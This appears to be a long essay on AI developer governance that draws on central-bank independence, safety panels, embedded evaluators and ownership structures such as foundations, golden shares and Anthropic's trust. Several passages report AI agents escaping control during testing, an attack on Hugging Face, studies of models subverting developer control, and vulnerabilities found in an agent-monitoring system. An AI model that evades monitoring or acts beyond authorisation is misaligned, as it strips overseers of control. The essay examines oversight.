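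The court did not decide whether the allegations against Cook amounted to cause, and it left Trump free to try again to remove her with a proper hearing. The White House then set up a three-member committee of inquiry that includes his chief economic adviser. The Los Angeles Times' *Federal Reserve's Cook refuses to participate in White House hearing* (2026) reports that in November Cook declined to attend a hearing planned for December. Her lawyer called the committee a façade for a decision already made. A "for cause" rule gives an official only procedural protection if the person who wants to remove her also chooses who judges the cause.

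Appointments are a slower route to control, because one loyal appointee changes little on a body with several members and staggered terms. Trump has installed a chair of his choice, Kevin Warsh, but remains one seat short of a majority on the board. Hindustan Times' *The Democratic surge will cap Trump's reach at the Fed* explains that November's elections gave Democrats the power to block further nominees in the Senate. An earlier Trump appointee, Stephen Miran, dissented in favour of easier policy at all six rate-setting meetings he attended, and another official joined him only once.

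### The model applied to a developer

Suppose a developer promises to release powerful models only with strong safeguards. Relying on that promise, customers build products, researchers take jobs at the company, and legislators turn to other subjects. Then a model is ready, but the safeguards would delay its release by three months while a rival is ahead. The developer would gain immediately from relaxing them, and the people who relied on its promise have already acted.

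For an AI developer, π is how lax the developer is, πᵉ is how lax outsiders expected it to be, and y is the advantage it gets from the difference. Outsiders who expect the temptation will give the promise little credit, even if the developer means it. Nobody has estimated λ or a for an AI company, and the equations should not be used to predict what one will do.

Inflation that everyone expects produces no extra output, but a careless release earns money even when everyone expects it. A developer therefore has a reason to be lax even if nobody believes its promises. In the central bank model, the policymaker's loss is also supposed to represent the public's, whereas a company's accounts leave out most of the harm to outsiders. A delegate who served the company's long-term interest perfectly would solve the time-inconsistency problem but not this one. The delegate has to care more about harm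 to outsiders than the board does, as Rogoff's banker cares more about inflation.

Blinder's objection is weaker for companies because investors in an AI developer are rarely satisfied with current sales, whereas a central banker can be content with normal output.

### What to delegate

The delegate could decide whether a model is released, whether a risk report's evidence supports its conclusion, or whether work may restart after an accident. It should not decide how much risk is acceptable, because that is a choice of goal and belongs in law or, failing that, in the company's published policy. Current policies often leave the goal open. For example, a delegate applying OpenAI's promise to "sufficiently minimize" risk would be choosing the goal as well as the means.

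Grading a risk report is the easiest decision to delegate because it is a technical judgement that does not require understanding the product schedule. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, has already reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report. It published its original review and an updated one that accounted for changes it expected Anthropic to make to the public report. A delegate would do the same job, but management could not proceed if the report failed.

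Release decisions have higher stakes, but many accidents happen before release. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition critical of OpenAI's restructuring, describes the events that led to the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026. On 27 June, OpenAI's responders linked suspicious activity by AI agents to a cybersecurity evaluation but advised that stopping it "was not required". On 4 July the agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI patched it and resumed the evaluations on 7 July, and the attack came that weekend. A delegate with power only over releases would have had no say in these decisions. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the problem.

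The 7 July decision is a good candidate for delegation. Restarts after a serious incident are infrequent and easy to define, and management has an obvious reason to want one quickly. The people running the evaluation could still stop it at any time without asking permission.

### How to set up the delegate

Management should not appoint the panel's members. On a panel of five, trustees could choose three and a public authority or a scientific academy, if one were willing, could choose two. Fourteen-year terms would be too long in a field where expertise goes out of date quickly, but one-year terms would keep members thinking about renewal. Single terms of five years, with one seat opening each year, would outlast most commercial emergencies. If the company wanted to dismiss a member for misconduct, an arbitrator that neither side controlled should judge the charge, because otherwise the party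 seeking the removal could also claim the power to decide whether it was justified, as happened in Cook's case.

The Federal Reserve pays its expenses from its own income, so it doesn't depend on Congress for an annual budget. A developer could deposit several years' funding in an account the panel controls, so that a funding cut after an unwelcome decision would take years to have any effect.

The panel would need its own technical staff, direct access to logs and test results, and private conversations with employees so that it didn't have to rely on management to report its own mistakes. In its November 2026 lawsuit against OpenAI, California alleges that the company admitted to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing but had publicly disclosed only 27, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).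 No court has tested the claim yet. A developer could reduce the risk of management withholding incidents from the panel by automatically sending every incident report to both at the same time.

If the board could not override the panel, a mistaken panel could hold up a useful model indefinitely, but an override that was easy to use would return the decision to management. Following Lohmann, the board might overrule the panel if at least five of its seven directors vote to do so and publish their reasons, signed by each director who voted to overrule.

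Lohmann's result also implies that a panel expecting to be overruled will give way beforehand. Outsiders will then see only a series of approvals and be unable to tell whether the developer was careful or the panel was timid. Central banks publish minutes and individual votes, and a safety panel could do the same, removing confidential details and including its first draft of each decision.

### The bodies that exist now

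| Body | Who chooses the members | What it can decide | What it knows |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | The board of the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls the company | Can require safeguards or stop a release | Briefings from management; no publicly known staff of its own |
| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | Existing trustees, in consultation with Anthropic | Mostly advises; approves reviewers and some Risk Reports | Risk Reports and regular briefings |
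| Evaluators inside Anthropic | Anthropic | Nothing, but METR will publish its findings | Access similar to an employee's |
| Evaluators inside OpenAI | OpenAI | Nothing, but they will publish findings | Access to material agreed for each project |

OpenAI's committee is the closest to a central bank. Under conditions that Delaware's attorney general obtained in 2025, the committee can stop a release even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow it, according to WGMD's *DE Attorney General Kathy Jennings Completes Review of OpenAI Recapitalization*. On safety questions, the company's directors may consider only its mission, not the stockholders' financial interests. The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, testified in the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that the committee had formally requested a delay twice. He said its requests for more data had held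 up a model at other times, and he reported no resistance.

That is a better record than most corporate committees have, though nobody outside the company knows which models the committee delayed or why. Its members serve part time, and Not For Private Gain found no public sign of staff dedicated to helping them oversee the company. It is unclear whether anyone told the members about the warnings before the Hugging Face attack.

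The members' independence is also weak, as a central bank's would be if most of its rate-setting committee also worked in the finance ministry. As of September 2026, Kolter was the only director of the foundation who did not also sit on the company's board. Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists a requirement for a second such director within a year. In the first ten months, OpenAI instead added two people to both boards, and each runs a company that is an OpenAI customer.

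Anthropic's trustees are more independent of management but have less to decide. Anthropic pays them only for their time and service. One of them, Ben Bernanke, used to chair the Federal Reserve, which sets interest rates, whereas the trust mainly advises. Anthropic expects him to contribute to its research on AI's economic effects, so his appointment isn't a sign that the trust will soon have powers like a central bank's.

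Embedded evaluators are a newer idea. In September 2026, Anthropic pledged to give outside evaluators access like an employee's, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match it. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had started and said that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess. But Anthropic's first named evaluator was the consulting firm Accenture, which already had a joint business group with Anthropic. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Anthropic pays Accenture directly for the work, and that a group of evaluators has published an open letter against such commercial ties.

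OpenAI's four evaluators have narrower terms. Apollo Research will have six people at OpenAI for four months to study whether models try to subvert their developer's control. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week visit to examine how well the company's own tests capture behaviour such as deception. Goodfire will work mainly for OpenAI's researchers. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger Mowshowitz (2026), welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that the access falls short of what Altman promised.

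Their right to publish has limits. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish something it learned from an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, though Apollo may disclose that OpenAI refused to confirm it. These terms are an improvement on those in June, when OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's (2026) post on its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol.

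Evaluators on contracts of a few weeks or months may hope for another one, much as a central bank governor might hope for reappointment. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) also warns that evaluators may achieve little if their findings don't affect decisions. OpenAI's committee has the power to stop a release, which the evaluators lack, but it has no known staff to do the kind of investigation they do. The easiest reform would be to have the evaluators report to the committee, which could then choose them, extend their contracts and set their questions.

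### Inflation is measured every month

A statistical agency publishes inflation monthly, so everyone can see when a central bank has missed its target. No comparable figure exists for catastrophic risk. Developers have had safety frameworks for about three years without a catastrophe. If the risk were the same each year, that record would rule out, with 95% confidence, only an annual risk above 63%. Ruling out an annual risk above 1% with the same confidence would take about 300 years without a catastrophe.

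For this reason, a good record is almost no evidence of whether a safety panel has been too strict, too lax or about right. Friedman's objection therefore applies more strongly to such a panel than to a central bank. In *Unelected Power* (2018), the former Bank of England deputy governor Paul Tucker argued that legislators should delegate to independent bodies only when they can state a clear goal and monitor progress towards it. A promise to avoid AI catastrophe would have difficulty meeting the monitoring condition.

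Walsh's contract would do harm here, because if a panel or an executive lost pay for each reported incident, the easiest way to earn more would be to look less hard for incidents.

Central banks' work on financial crises is a closer equivalent. Because crises may be decades apart, central banks test the safety of commercial banks by simulating a severe recession and checking whether each bank's capital would survive it. AI evaluators have begun to run similar tests. One employee each from METR and Redwood Research spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's system for monitoring its internal AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities.

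Repeated assessments would come closer to a regular statistic. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examined how Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used AI agents internally. METR judged that the agents could plausibly have started small unauthorised operations, but not ones that would be very hard to shut down. It ran a second assessment between August and October. Two assessments are too few to show a trend, and the method will have to change as the models do. METR also found that its measurement of GPT-5.6 Sol's abilities depended heavily on scoring choices. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood said it is very difficult to make test results informative beyond the settings tested.

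A panel could still build a record that outsiders could check by publishing, before each release, its estimates of how likely testers are to defeat the safeguards within 60 days and how many serious incidents will occur. Central bankers already rely on forecasts because a change in interest rates can take more than a year to affect prices. After twenty forecasts, outsiders could easily identify a panel that consistently predicted too much trouble or too little. But a panel could be accurate about small failures and still be wrong about the rare failure that matters most. Until there is a better test, a developer has more reason to delegate grading and restarts, where the panel can publish evidence for each decision, than to give it full discretion over safety.

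## Foundation ownership, golden shares and dual-class stock

A safety panel's powers last only as long as the company's owners allow, because whoever controls most of the votes can usually elect directors who will abolish the panel. In an ordinary company, each share carries one vote and an equal claim on the profits, so anyone with enough money can buy control. A mission lock is an ownership or voting arrangement that separates voting power from financial stake, and is meant to keep a company to its stated purpose whoever holds its shares.

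### Foundations that own companies

An industrial foundation is a nonprofit that controls a business. The economist Steen Thomsen lists Carlsberg, Ikea, Rolex and Bosch among the companies that such foundations own. He notes that the foundations usually combine ownership with philanthropy but put the business first.

The Danish drug company Novo Nordisk is one of the largest companies controlled by a foundation. The Novo Nordisk Foundation holds about 28% of its stock but 77% of the votes, because the foundation's A shares carry ten times as many votes as the B shares that investors can buy. The foundation's charter forbids it to sell the A shares. The foundation has no owners, so nobody can buy it, and its board mostly chooses its own members. Under Danish law, a founder can't take back a company given to a foundation, and the board needs a public authority's consent to change the charter.

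The foundation used its votes in 2025, after Novo Nordisk lost ground to Eli Lilly in weight-loss drugs and its share price fell by more than half. The foundation wanted to replace more of the company's directors than the board did. In October, the chair and six other directors announced they would leave, and a month later the foundation's chair, Lars Rebien Sørensen, also became the company's chair. The dispute was about commercial performance, and neither side proposed changing the company's purpose, but it showed that a foundation with 28% of the stock can replace a board within weeks.

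A foundation can also decide to give up control. In 2002, the trust that controls Hershey tried to sell the chocolate company, mainly to diversify its investments. Pennsylvania's attorney general, who supervises charities, got a court to halt the sale, and the trustees then turned down a $12.5 billion offer. Carlsberg's foundation took a smaller step in 2007. Its charter had required it to keep a majority of the brewer's capital, and it got the minimum lowered to a quarter, provided that it kept a majority of the votes. Carlsberg could then issue shares to pay for a large acquisition.

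### Do foundation-owned companies do better?

Thomsen and his colleagues found that Danish foundation-owned companies replace their managers less often, borrow less and survive longer than other companies. Supporters of foundation ownership often say that a company owned this way has a 60% chance of lasting 40 years, compared with 10% for others.

The gap may be due more to which companies end up in foundations than to what foundations do for them. Suppose that every company has a 10% chance of failing in each of its first 20 years and a 1% chance in each later year. Only about 10% of new companies would then last 40 years. But a founder usually hands a company over after it has succeeded. A company that was 20 years old at the handover would have a 67% chance of lasting another 40 years, even if the foundation made no difference. Researchers who start from today's foundations also miss those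 that have sold or lost their companies. A fair test has to compare companies of the same age, size and industry, starting from the date of the handover.

The evidence on profits is mixed. Thomsen and Caspar Rose (2004) found that listed Danish companies owned by foundations did no worse than others. *Foundation Owned Firms in Germany* compares foundation-owned companies with similar family firms and reports that they had more cautious financing and somewhat weaker financial performance. The theory that managers become lazy without owners who want profits predicts a much larger penalty than either study found.

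Hansmann and Thomsen (2021), in *The Governance of Foundation-Owned Firms*, measured "managerial distance", the degree to which different people run the foundation and the company, and found that companies with more of it performed better. A distant foundation can judge managers as an outside owner would, whereas directors who sit on both boards have to judge their own work. Novo Nordisk's managerial distance fell when Sørensen became chair of both bodies, and OpenAI's is low because its foundation shares nearly all its directors with the company. But distance can also weaken safety oversight, because a foundation that learns about models only from occasional briefings may not notice a problem.

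The Danish record is a weak guide to what happens when a foundation asks a company to give up a lot of money. In *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, Fried and Reiter (2026) argue that Novo Nordisk and Hershey have avoided severe conflict because their foundations want nearly the same things as investors. Novo Nordisk's foundation pays for research grants out of dividends, so it benefits when the company sells more medicine. A foundation devoted to AI safety, by contrast, might have to stop a profitable product.

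American developers would also find the Danish model hard to copy. Since 1969, US tax law has generally barred a private foundation and its insiders from together holding more than 20% of a business's voting stock. An exception introduced in 2018 applies only if the foundation owns all of the company, which rules out outside investors.

### Golden shares

A golden share lets its holder veto certain acts but usually carries no other votes and no meaningful share of the profits. The company's articles list these acts, such as selling a major division or letting one investor own more than 15% of the stock. The articles also require the holder's written consent for any change to the list.

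The British government kept shares of this kind, typically worth £1, when it privatised state companies in the 1980s, but it didn't always use them. The carmaker Jaguar had a golden share that capped any one holding at 15% until the end of 1990. When Ford bid for Jaguar in 1989, the government waived the cap more than a year early, and Ford bought the company. Like Schelling's bet on the price of a house, the cap was binding only as long as the party that could waive it refused to do so.

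The European Court of Justice has ruled against other golden shares. In a series of cases from 2002, it found that such vetoes can deter investors from other member states and so restrict the free movement of capital. France lost its veto over the oil company Elf Aquitaine because the decree that created it gave no precise criteria for using it. Britain lost its golden share in BAA, which owned Heathrow, in 2003, and a Spanish-led group bought the company three years later.

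Belgium won its case because its government could oppose certain transfers of gas and electricity infrastructure only after the company had announced them, within a fixed period and on stated energy-supply grounds, and the company could challenge the decision in court. These rulings limit what states may do, and they wouldn't apply to a veto that a developer gave to a private foundation. But similar conditions would reduce the risk of hold-up by a private veto holder.

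The United States took a golden share in June 2025, as a condition of letting the Japanese company Nippon Steel buy U.S. Steel. The government's consent is necessary for, among other things:

- moving the headquarters out of Pittsburgh or changing the company's name
- cutting the $11 billion of investment that Nippon promised by 2028
- moving jobs or production abroad
- closing certain plants before agreed dates

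The charter gives these decisions to Donald Trump or his designee while he is president, and to the Treasury and Commerce departments afterwards. In September 2025, U.S. Steel told workers at Granite City, Illinois, that it would stop processing steel slabs there. The Wall Street Journal reported that the commerce secretary then called the chief executive and said the government would use its rights. The company dropped the plan. The threat of a veto was enough, but it also gave a politician a say in the company's production schedule.

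A developer could put "any loosening of the safety policy" on a list like this one. The holder would then have to tell loosening from tightening, which is difficult, and an indifferent holder could still agree to everything.

### The 1% veto share

Steward-ownership is a private arrangement with a similar veto. People who work in or lead the company hold nearly all the votes but cannot sell them for profit, while investors may receive dividends without votes. A separate foundation holds a small voting share, often 1%, and can veto any sale of the company or any change that would recombine voting rights with rights to profits.

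In 2018, the owners of Ecosia, a German search engine that spends its profits on planting trees, gave a share of this kind to the Purpose Foundation. The veto prevents anyone from selling Ecosia or taking its profits out, but Purpose has no say in how the managers run the search engine.

Purpose is close to the kind of institution Schelling recommended, one with too much to lose by renegotiating. If it ever agreed to a lucrative sale, other companies would have little reason to trust it with their veto shares. But it is a small organisation, and it has not yet faced an offer as large as a leading AI developer could attract.

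### Dual-class stock

Many founders keep control through a second class of stock with extra votes. Suppose a company has 100 million shares. The founder owns 10 million with ten votes each, and the public owns 90 million with one vote each. The founder has 100 million of the 190 million votes, or 53%, with only 10% of the stock. At ten votes a share, he keeps a majority as long as he owns more than one eleventh of the company, or about 9.1%. If the company raises money by issuing another 20 million ordinary shares, his stake falls to 8.3% and he has less than 48% of the votes. AI developers need so much capital that a founder might want more than ten votes per share, or might have to sell new investors non-voting stock.

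High-vote shares usually convert to ordinary shares when the founder sells them, so the founder can end the arrangement at any time. Other shareholders usually can't end it unless the charter contains a sunset clause, which sets a date or event after which every share has one vote.

Lucian Bebchuk and Kobi Kastiel made the best-known case against dual-class structures with no sunset in *The Untenable Case for Perpetual Dual-Class Stock* (2017). They accept that a founder may be the best person to run a young company, but argue that his control becomes riskier over time because his skills may stop fitting the business, he ages, and his votes may pass to heirs with no particular talent for running it. One of their examples is Sumner Redstone, who still controlled the media companies Viacom and CBS in his nineties, while a court heard claims that he was no longer mentally competent.

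His incentives also get worse as he sells down his stake. If a pet project costs the company $100 million and is worth $15 million to a founder with 10% of the stock, he gains by going ahead, since his share of the loss is only $10 million. For the same reason, he may keep the dual-class structure after it has become harmful, because ending it would take away his control and give him only a tenth of the benefit to the company. Bebchuk and Kastiel propose that the structure expire after, say, ten or fifteen years unless shareholders unconnected to the founder vote to extend it.

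Studies of market value fit this argument. Martijn Cremers, Beni Lauterbach and Anete Pajuste found that newly listed dual-class companies were worth more, relative to their assets, than similar companies with one class of stock, but that this premium disappeared within about a decade and became a discount. In 2018 Robert Jackson, then a member of the Securities and Exchange Commission, compared 157 dual-class companies and found that, seven or more years after listing, those with perpetual structures traded at a substantial discount to those with sunsets. Neither comparison proves that the voting rules caused the difference, because founders who agree to a sunset may be more confident or less self-interested to begin with.

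Zohar Goshen and Assaf Hamdani defend the founder's control in *Corporate Control and Idiosyncratic Vision* (2016). A founder may believe in a plan whose value he can't prove to investors, and secure control lets him pursue it through years of poor results. Investors know the voting rules before they buy, so they can pay less for the shares or not buy them. A sunset clause that ends the founder's extra voting power on a fixed date could remove a good founder at the worst moment.

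The founder's small stake both helps and harms a safety commitment. If he owns 10% of the company and cancels a release that would have earned it $1 billion, he loses only $100 million, so he doesn't need to care about safety as much as a sole owner would to make the same decision. A lower share price isn't evidence that a mission lock has failed, since the lock exists so that someone can turn down profits. An ordinary sunset clause would end the founder's extra votes and leave control with shareholders, who mostly gain from looser rules. A developer that wanted to avoid control by an ageing founder could have his extra votes pass to trustees instead.

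### Ben & Jerry's under Unilever

Ben Cohen and Jerry Greenfield used dual-class stock to control their ice cream company, Ben & Jerry's, after it sold shares to the public in 1984. By 1999 the stock had fallen by almost half from its peak. In 2000 Unilever offered $43.60 a share, nearly 25% above the market price. According to The Seattle Times' *$326 million persuades Ben & Jerry's to sell out* (2000), neither founder favoured the sale, but shareholders were pressing for it. Vermont law let directors consider the community's interests and the value of staying independent, so the board could probably have refused the offer. Unilever (2000) announced that any high-vote shares not tendered would automatically become ordinary shares.

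The sellers negotiated a contract to protect the company's social mission. Fried and Reiter describe a board of eleven. Unilever filled two seats, and the nine independent directors chose one another and their successors. The board was primarily responsible for the social mission and the integrity of the brand, while Unilever controlled finance and operations and appointed the chief executive. Food Online (2000) reported that two board members could sue Unilever, at Unilever's expense, if it broke the agreement.

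For two decades, Unilever and the Ben & Jerry's board settled their disputes in private. The board says it stopped Unilever's chosen chief executive from closing a plant in Waterbury, Vermont, in 2008. In July 2021 the board decided, against Unilever's wishes, to end sales in Israeli-occupied territory by not renewing its Israeli licensee's licence. Without the board's approval, the chief executive added a sentence to the public announcement saying that Ben & Jerry's would stay in Israel under a different arrangement. Several American states sold their Unilever stock in response. In 2022 Unilever gave the licensee permanent rights to make and sell the ice cream in Israel and the territories under its Hebrew and Arabic names. The board sued Unilever, reached a settlement, and later sued again.

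Fried and Reiter call this "double trouble", because the directors hurt investors and got the opposite of what they wanted. They are right about the sales. The damage to investors is harder to measure, because Unilever published disappointing results at about the same time as the announcement. Their argument that such directors are dangerous in general also rests on very few companies. Fried has been an expert witness in an arbitration connected to one of the disputes.

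In December 2025, Unilever spun off its ice cream brands, including Ben & Jerry's, as The Magnum Ice Cream Company. Fried told Gioino (2026), in *Harvard Law*, that Ben & Jerry's independent directors "couldn't easily be removed", but the new owner took less than two months to remove them. It introduced nine-year term limits that counted time already served, which forced out three directors, including the chair, Anuradha Mittal. Insurance Journal's *Ben & Jerry's Board Says More Directors Face Removal* (2025) reports that three others had to complete training, accept new eligibility rules and sign what the board called an "allegiance pledge", or lose their seats. By 23 January, six of the eight members had gone and the remaining two had links to the owners, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ben & Jerry's Independent Directors Edged Out in Magnum Feud* (2026). Because the owner could change who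 was allowed to serve on the board, it did not have to abolish the board's powers.

Stempel reports in *Judge narrows Ben & Jerry's lawsuit accusing Unilever of silencing social activism* that in August 2026 a federal judge dismissed seven of the ten claims in the directors' lawsuit and part of an eighth. The judge held that the merger agreement gave the independent directors no right to sue on the company's behalf, including over the appointment and removal of directors. They may still challenge the eligibility rules and pursue missed payments in their own names.

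Five days later the company named three new independent directors and signalled that it would replace its charitable foundation, as Wells-Spackman (2026) reports in *Ben & Jerry's legacy hits bumpy patch with latest turn in corporate*. Cohen says the appointments were improper, and the company says they follow the merger agreement. Mirza (2026), in *Ben & Jerry's adds three board members to boost social mission*, says the new directors have experience in civil rights, free speech and environmental justice. The company still campaigns, which counts against the claim that its owner has silenced it completely. Food Processing's *While Ben Cohen Continues To Fight, Ben & Jerry's Shows its New* (2026) quotes a spokesperson on the company's recent criticism of the Trump administration over mail-in voting.

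In late October, the founders were exploring a deal to move the brand into employee ownership, according to Reuters' *Les fondateurs de Ben & Jerry's envisageraient une opération visant à séparer*. Magnum replied that Ben & Jerry's wasn't for sale. By then the board had five independent members again, but whether the owner had any right to choose them was still disputed.

### A secure owner who changes his mind

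All of these arrangements are designed for threats from someone other than the controller, who holds the votes. The table compares that case with the one in which the controller wants looser rules.

| Arrangement | A buyer wants the company | The controller wants to loosen the safety policy |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial foundation | The foundation can refuse | It can go ahead unless its own charter forbids it |
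| Founder with high-vote stock | The founder can refuse | He can go ahead |
| Steward-ownership | The holder of the veto share can refuse | The stewards can go ahead |
| Golden share | The holder can refuse if sales are on the list | The holder can refuse if loosening is on the list |
| Contractual board, as at Ben & Jerry's | The board can't stop a sale of the parent | The board can object if the contract covers safety and lets it sue |

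Mark Zuckerberg has about 13% of Meta's stock and about 61% of its votes. In January 2025 he announced that Meta would loosen its rules on hateful speech, a change no investor could have forced. An AI developer with an equally secure controlling shareholder would be safe from a hostile bidder, but its safety policy would last only as long as that shareholder wanted to keep it. To bind the shareholder as well, the company would have to require someone else's consent to loosen the policy.

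## Anthropic's trust and OpenAI's foundation as locks on the mission

Two separate bodies, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust and a nonprofit called the OpenAI Foundation, can each choose most or all of their company's directors. Either could hold a founder or new shareholders to the company's safety commitments, but only while it keeps its powers. The rules for changing or abolishing these bodies are therefore, in practice, the rules for amending the mission.

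### How the trust got its majority

Anthropic created the trust in 2023, when it amended its charter at the close of its Series C funding round. The amendment added a class of stock, Class T, that lets the trust elect and remove directors. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that the company wanted its directors to balance profit and public benefit properly when a decision's consequences would "reach far beyond Anthropic".

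Anthropic's executives picked the first five trustees, who included Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher. The trustees have since elected their own successors, for terms of one year. By October 2026, Neil "Buddy" Shah, the chair, was the only original trustee left, and one of the five seats was empty.

The trust's power grew in stages, and it was promised a majority of the board within four years. In mid-2024 it chose one of five directors, and Anthropic expected this to rise to two in July and three in November. But the trust was slow to fill its seats. Ewan Kingston, a business ethics professor, notes that its appointees became a majority only in April 2026, when Vas Narasimhan joined the board. If Anthropic kept to its schedule, the trust had been entitled to a majority for 17 months by then.

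The trust's authority is still indirect. It cannot dismiss the chief executive, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that, according to the prospectus, the trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy. To change a decision, they have to advise the directors or replace them.

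### The stockholders' failsafe

The trust's designers let a large enough supermajority of stockholders change or end it without the trustees' consent. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) explains that the required supermajority rises over time because the company will have more experience of the trust, and more need for commitment as its technology grows more powerful. Constitutional amendment rules, by contrast, are usually as strict in the first year, when nobody knows how the text will work in practice, as they are in the fiftieth.

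*Anthropic’s Certificate of Incorporation*, a post from the blog AI Lab Watch, quotes the thresholds in an early version of the certificate. Changing the trust's terms took one of two combinations of votes:

- a set share of the founders' voting stock, half of the Series A preferred stock, and 75% of the other voting preferred stock
- 85% of all voting power, leaving out the trust's own stock

The post only tentatively identified this as the failsafe Anthropic had described. If it was, any group with slightly more than 15% of the votes could have blocked the 85% route. The other route needed both the founders and the Series A investors, whose round was led by Jaan Tallinn, a funder of research on existential risk. Neither route counted non-voting preferred stock, so a large investor holding only that stock had no say.

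By October 2026, the certificate protected the Class T share better than it protected the trustees. loops found no provision in the certificate letting other stockholders override the trust. Delaware law also gives a class of stock its own vote on any charter amendment that would harm its rights, so the trustees could block an amendment that removed the share's powers. The failsafe presumably works through the trust agreement, which loops notes was unpublished. The agreement might, for example, let stockholders replace the trustees or change their instructions without altering the share.

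### Five classes of stock

Anthropic's shares began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October, describes five classes of common stock.

| Class | Who holds it | What it votes on | Economic rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| T | The trust (one share) | Electing and removing the Class T directors, a majority of the board | None |
| F | A company owned by seven founders (one share) | General stockholder matters, including the other directors, with 50.1% of the vote | None |
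| A | The public, the founders and other investors | The same general matters, with the remaining 49.9% | Full |
| E | Employees other than the founders | A few specified matters | None |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | Nothing, unless the law requires a vote | Full |

Founder control was a late addition. *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (Legal 500, 2026) compares seven drafts of Anthropic's prospectus and finds no founder shares in the first. In September, Anthropic asked its shareholders to approve the founders' voting control, according to The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO*. The founders' shares, called Class F, have no expiry date, and Anthropic can't dilute them by issuing more stock.

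The founders own much less of the company than they control. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, reports that each founder has about 240 million Class A shares and that Anthropic put 846.8 million shares, about 5% of the company, into a fund for public benefit. These figures imply that the seven founders together own about 10%. They have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which would leave them with about 2% of the company but still at least 50.1% of the general vote.

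The seven founders decide by majority how to vote the Class F share, so any four of them can control it, as Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* notes. If they can't reach a majority, the share generally follows the split among Class A holders. A tie is impossible while all seven vote yes or no, but if one left, a 3–3 tie would let the public stockholders decide.

The trust chose four of the seven directors before the offering, while common stockholders chose two and preferred stockholders one. Class T directors are still meant to be a majority, but thezvi warns that one of the seats in that majority is "trickier". If someone outside the trust has a say in filling it, the trustees can be sure of filling only three of the seven seats. The founders could fill three others, and the seventh director could decide any vote that divided the two groups.

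### When founders leave

Libnanews' *Anthropic* describes the terms in the final prospectus. If fewer than three eligible founders remain for 90 consecutive days, a further 450-day period begins. When it ends, about a year and a half in all, the company takes back the Class F share without paying for it. Until the number falls below three, departures concentrate control among the remaining founders, and with three left, two would normally be enough to direct 50.1% of the vote.

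Once Class F stock expires, Class A holders will elect the directors whom the trust doesn't choose. A Reuters report carried by KSL says the board will then divide into three groups of similar size with staggered three-year terms, which makes a hostile takeover slower. The trust keeps its seats, and thezvi expects it to run the company from then on. thezvi also notes that the employees' Class E stock expires at the same time as Class F.

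Anthropic has also planned for the possibility that the trust loses its Class T stock. According to KSL, if the stock passed to someone not bound by the company's mission, the directors would still have to follow the charter's public benefit provisions.

### Who can overrule the trustees now

Before the offering, the failsafe depended largely on investors. Now, according to thezvi, the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. It is less clear how large a majority of each group this takes, or whether a supermajority of ordinary stockholders can still end the trust.

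If the vote counted Class F, the founders could block any such attempt by ordinary stockholders, because everyone else has only 49.9% of the votes. If the old 85% test also survived, the founders would need about 70% of the Class A votes to remove the trust themselves. Either way, investors who wanted a more profitable and less cautious company could not remove it against the founders' wishes.

That protects the trust from investors, but management is at least as likely to threaten a safety commitment. The founders include the chief executive and the president, and the employees work for them. If the trustees removed directors to stop management from loosening the commitment, the people best placed to overrule the trustees would be on management's side.

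The distribution of Class E stock might help. thezvi reports that employees receive it almost entirely in proportion to the shares they have pledged to charity, so the people with the most votes have given up a large personal gain. They may still have a respectable reason to want the company to grow, though, since a higher share price means more money for the causes they support, such as malaria treatment or AI safety research.

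When OpenAI's staff forced Sam Altman's return in November 2023, Anthropic's investors and clients asked whether the same could happen at Anthropic. TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI's Mistakes* reports that Brian Israel, the general counsel, told them it couldn't. He was right that the structures differed, because Anthropic's trustees choose directors rather than serving as the board. But Anthropic has since given its employees a formal role in overruling the trustees, who choose most of the board, whereas OpenAI's employees managed to overrule their board only by threatening to quit.

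### Whether the trust is powerless

According to AI Lab Watch's post *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, stockholders could apparently overrule, modify or abolish the trust. Anthropic had published few details, and outsiders could not tell whether the trustees could do anything stockholders disliked. Even lawyers acting in good faith could easily produce a trust that failed in practice, because it is hard to draft one that can frustrate people with enormous financial incentives.

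Anthropic's designers had called the trust a modest experiment, and there should be a way to end an experiment. Without one, the company would be stuck with five self-selecting trustees even if they became incompetent or pursued some cause of their own. Fried and Reiter, whose study of Ben & Jerry's made them wary of mission boards, see it as an advantage that a supermajority of investors could terminate the trust. Fortune (2026) reports that they preferred Anthropic's structure to OpenAI's, and that this power was the main difference. Safety advocates and investors' lawyers wanted opposite things from the termination clause.

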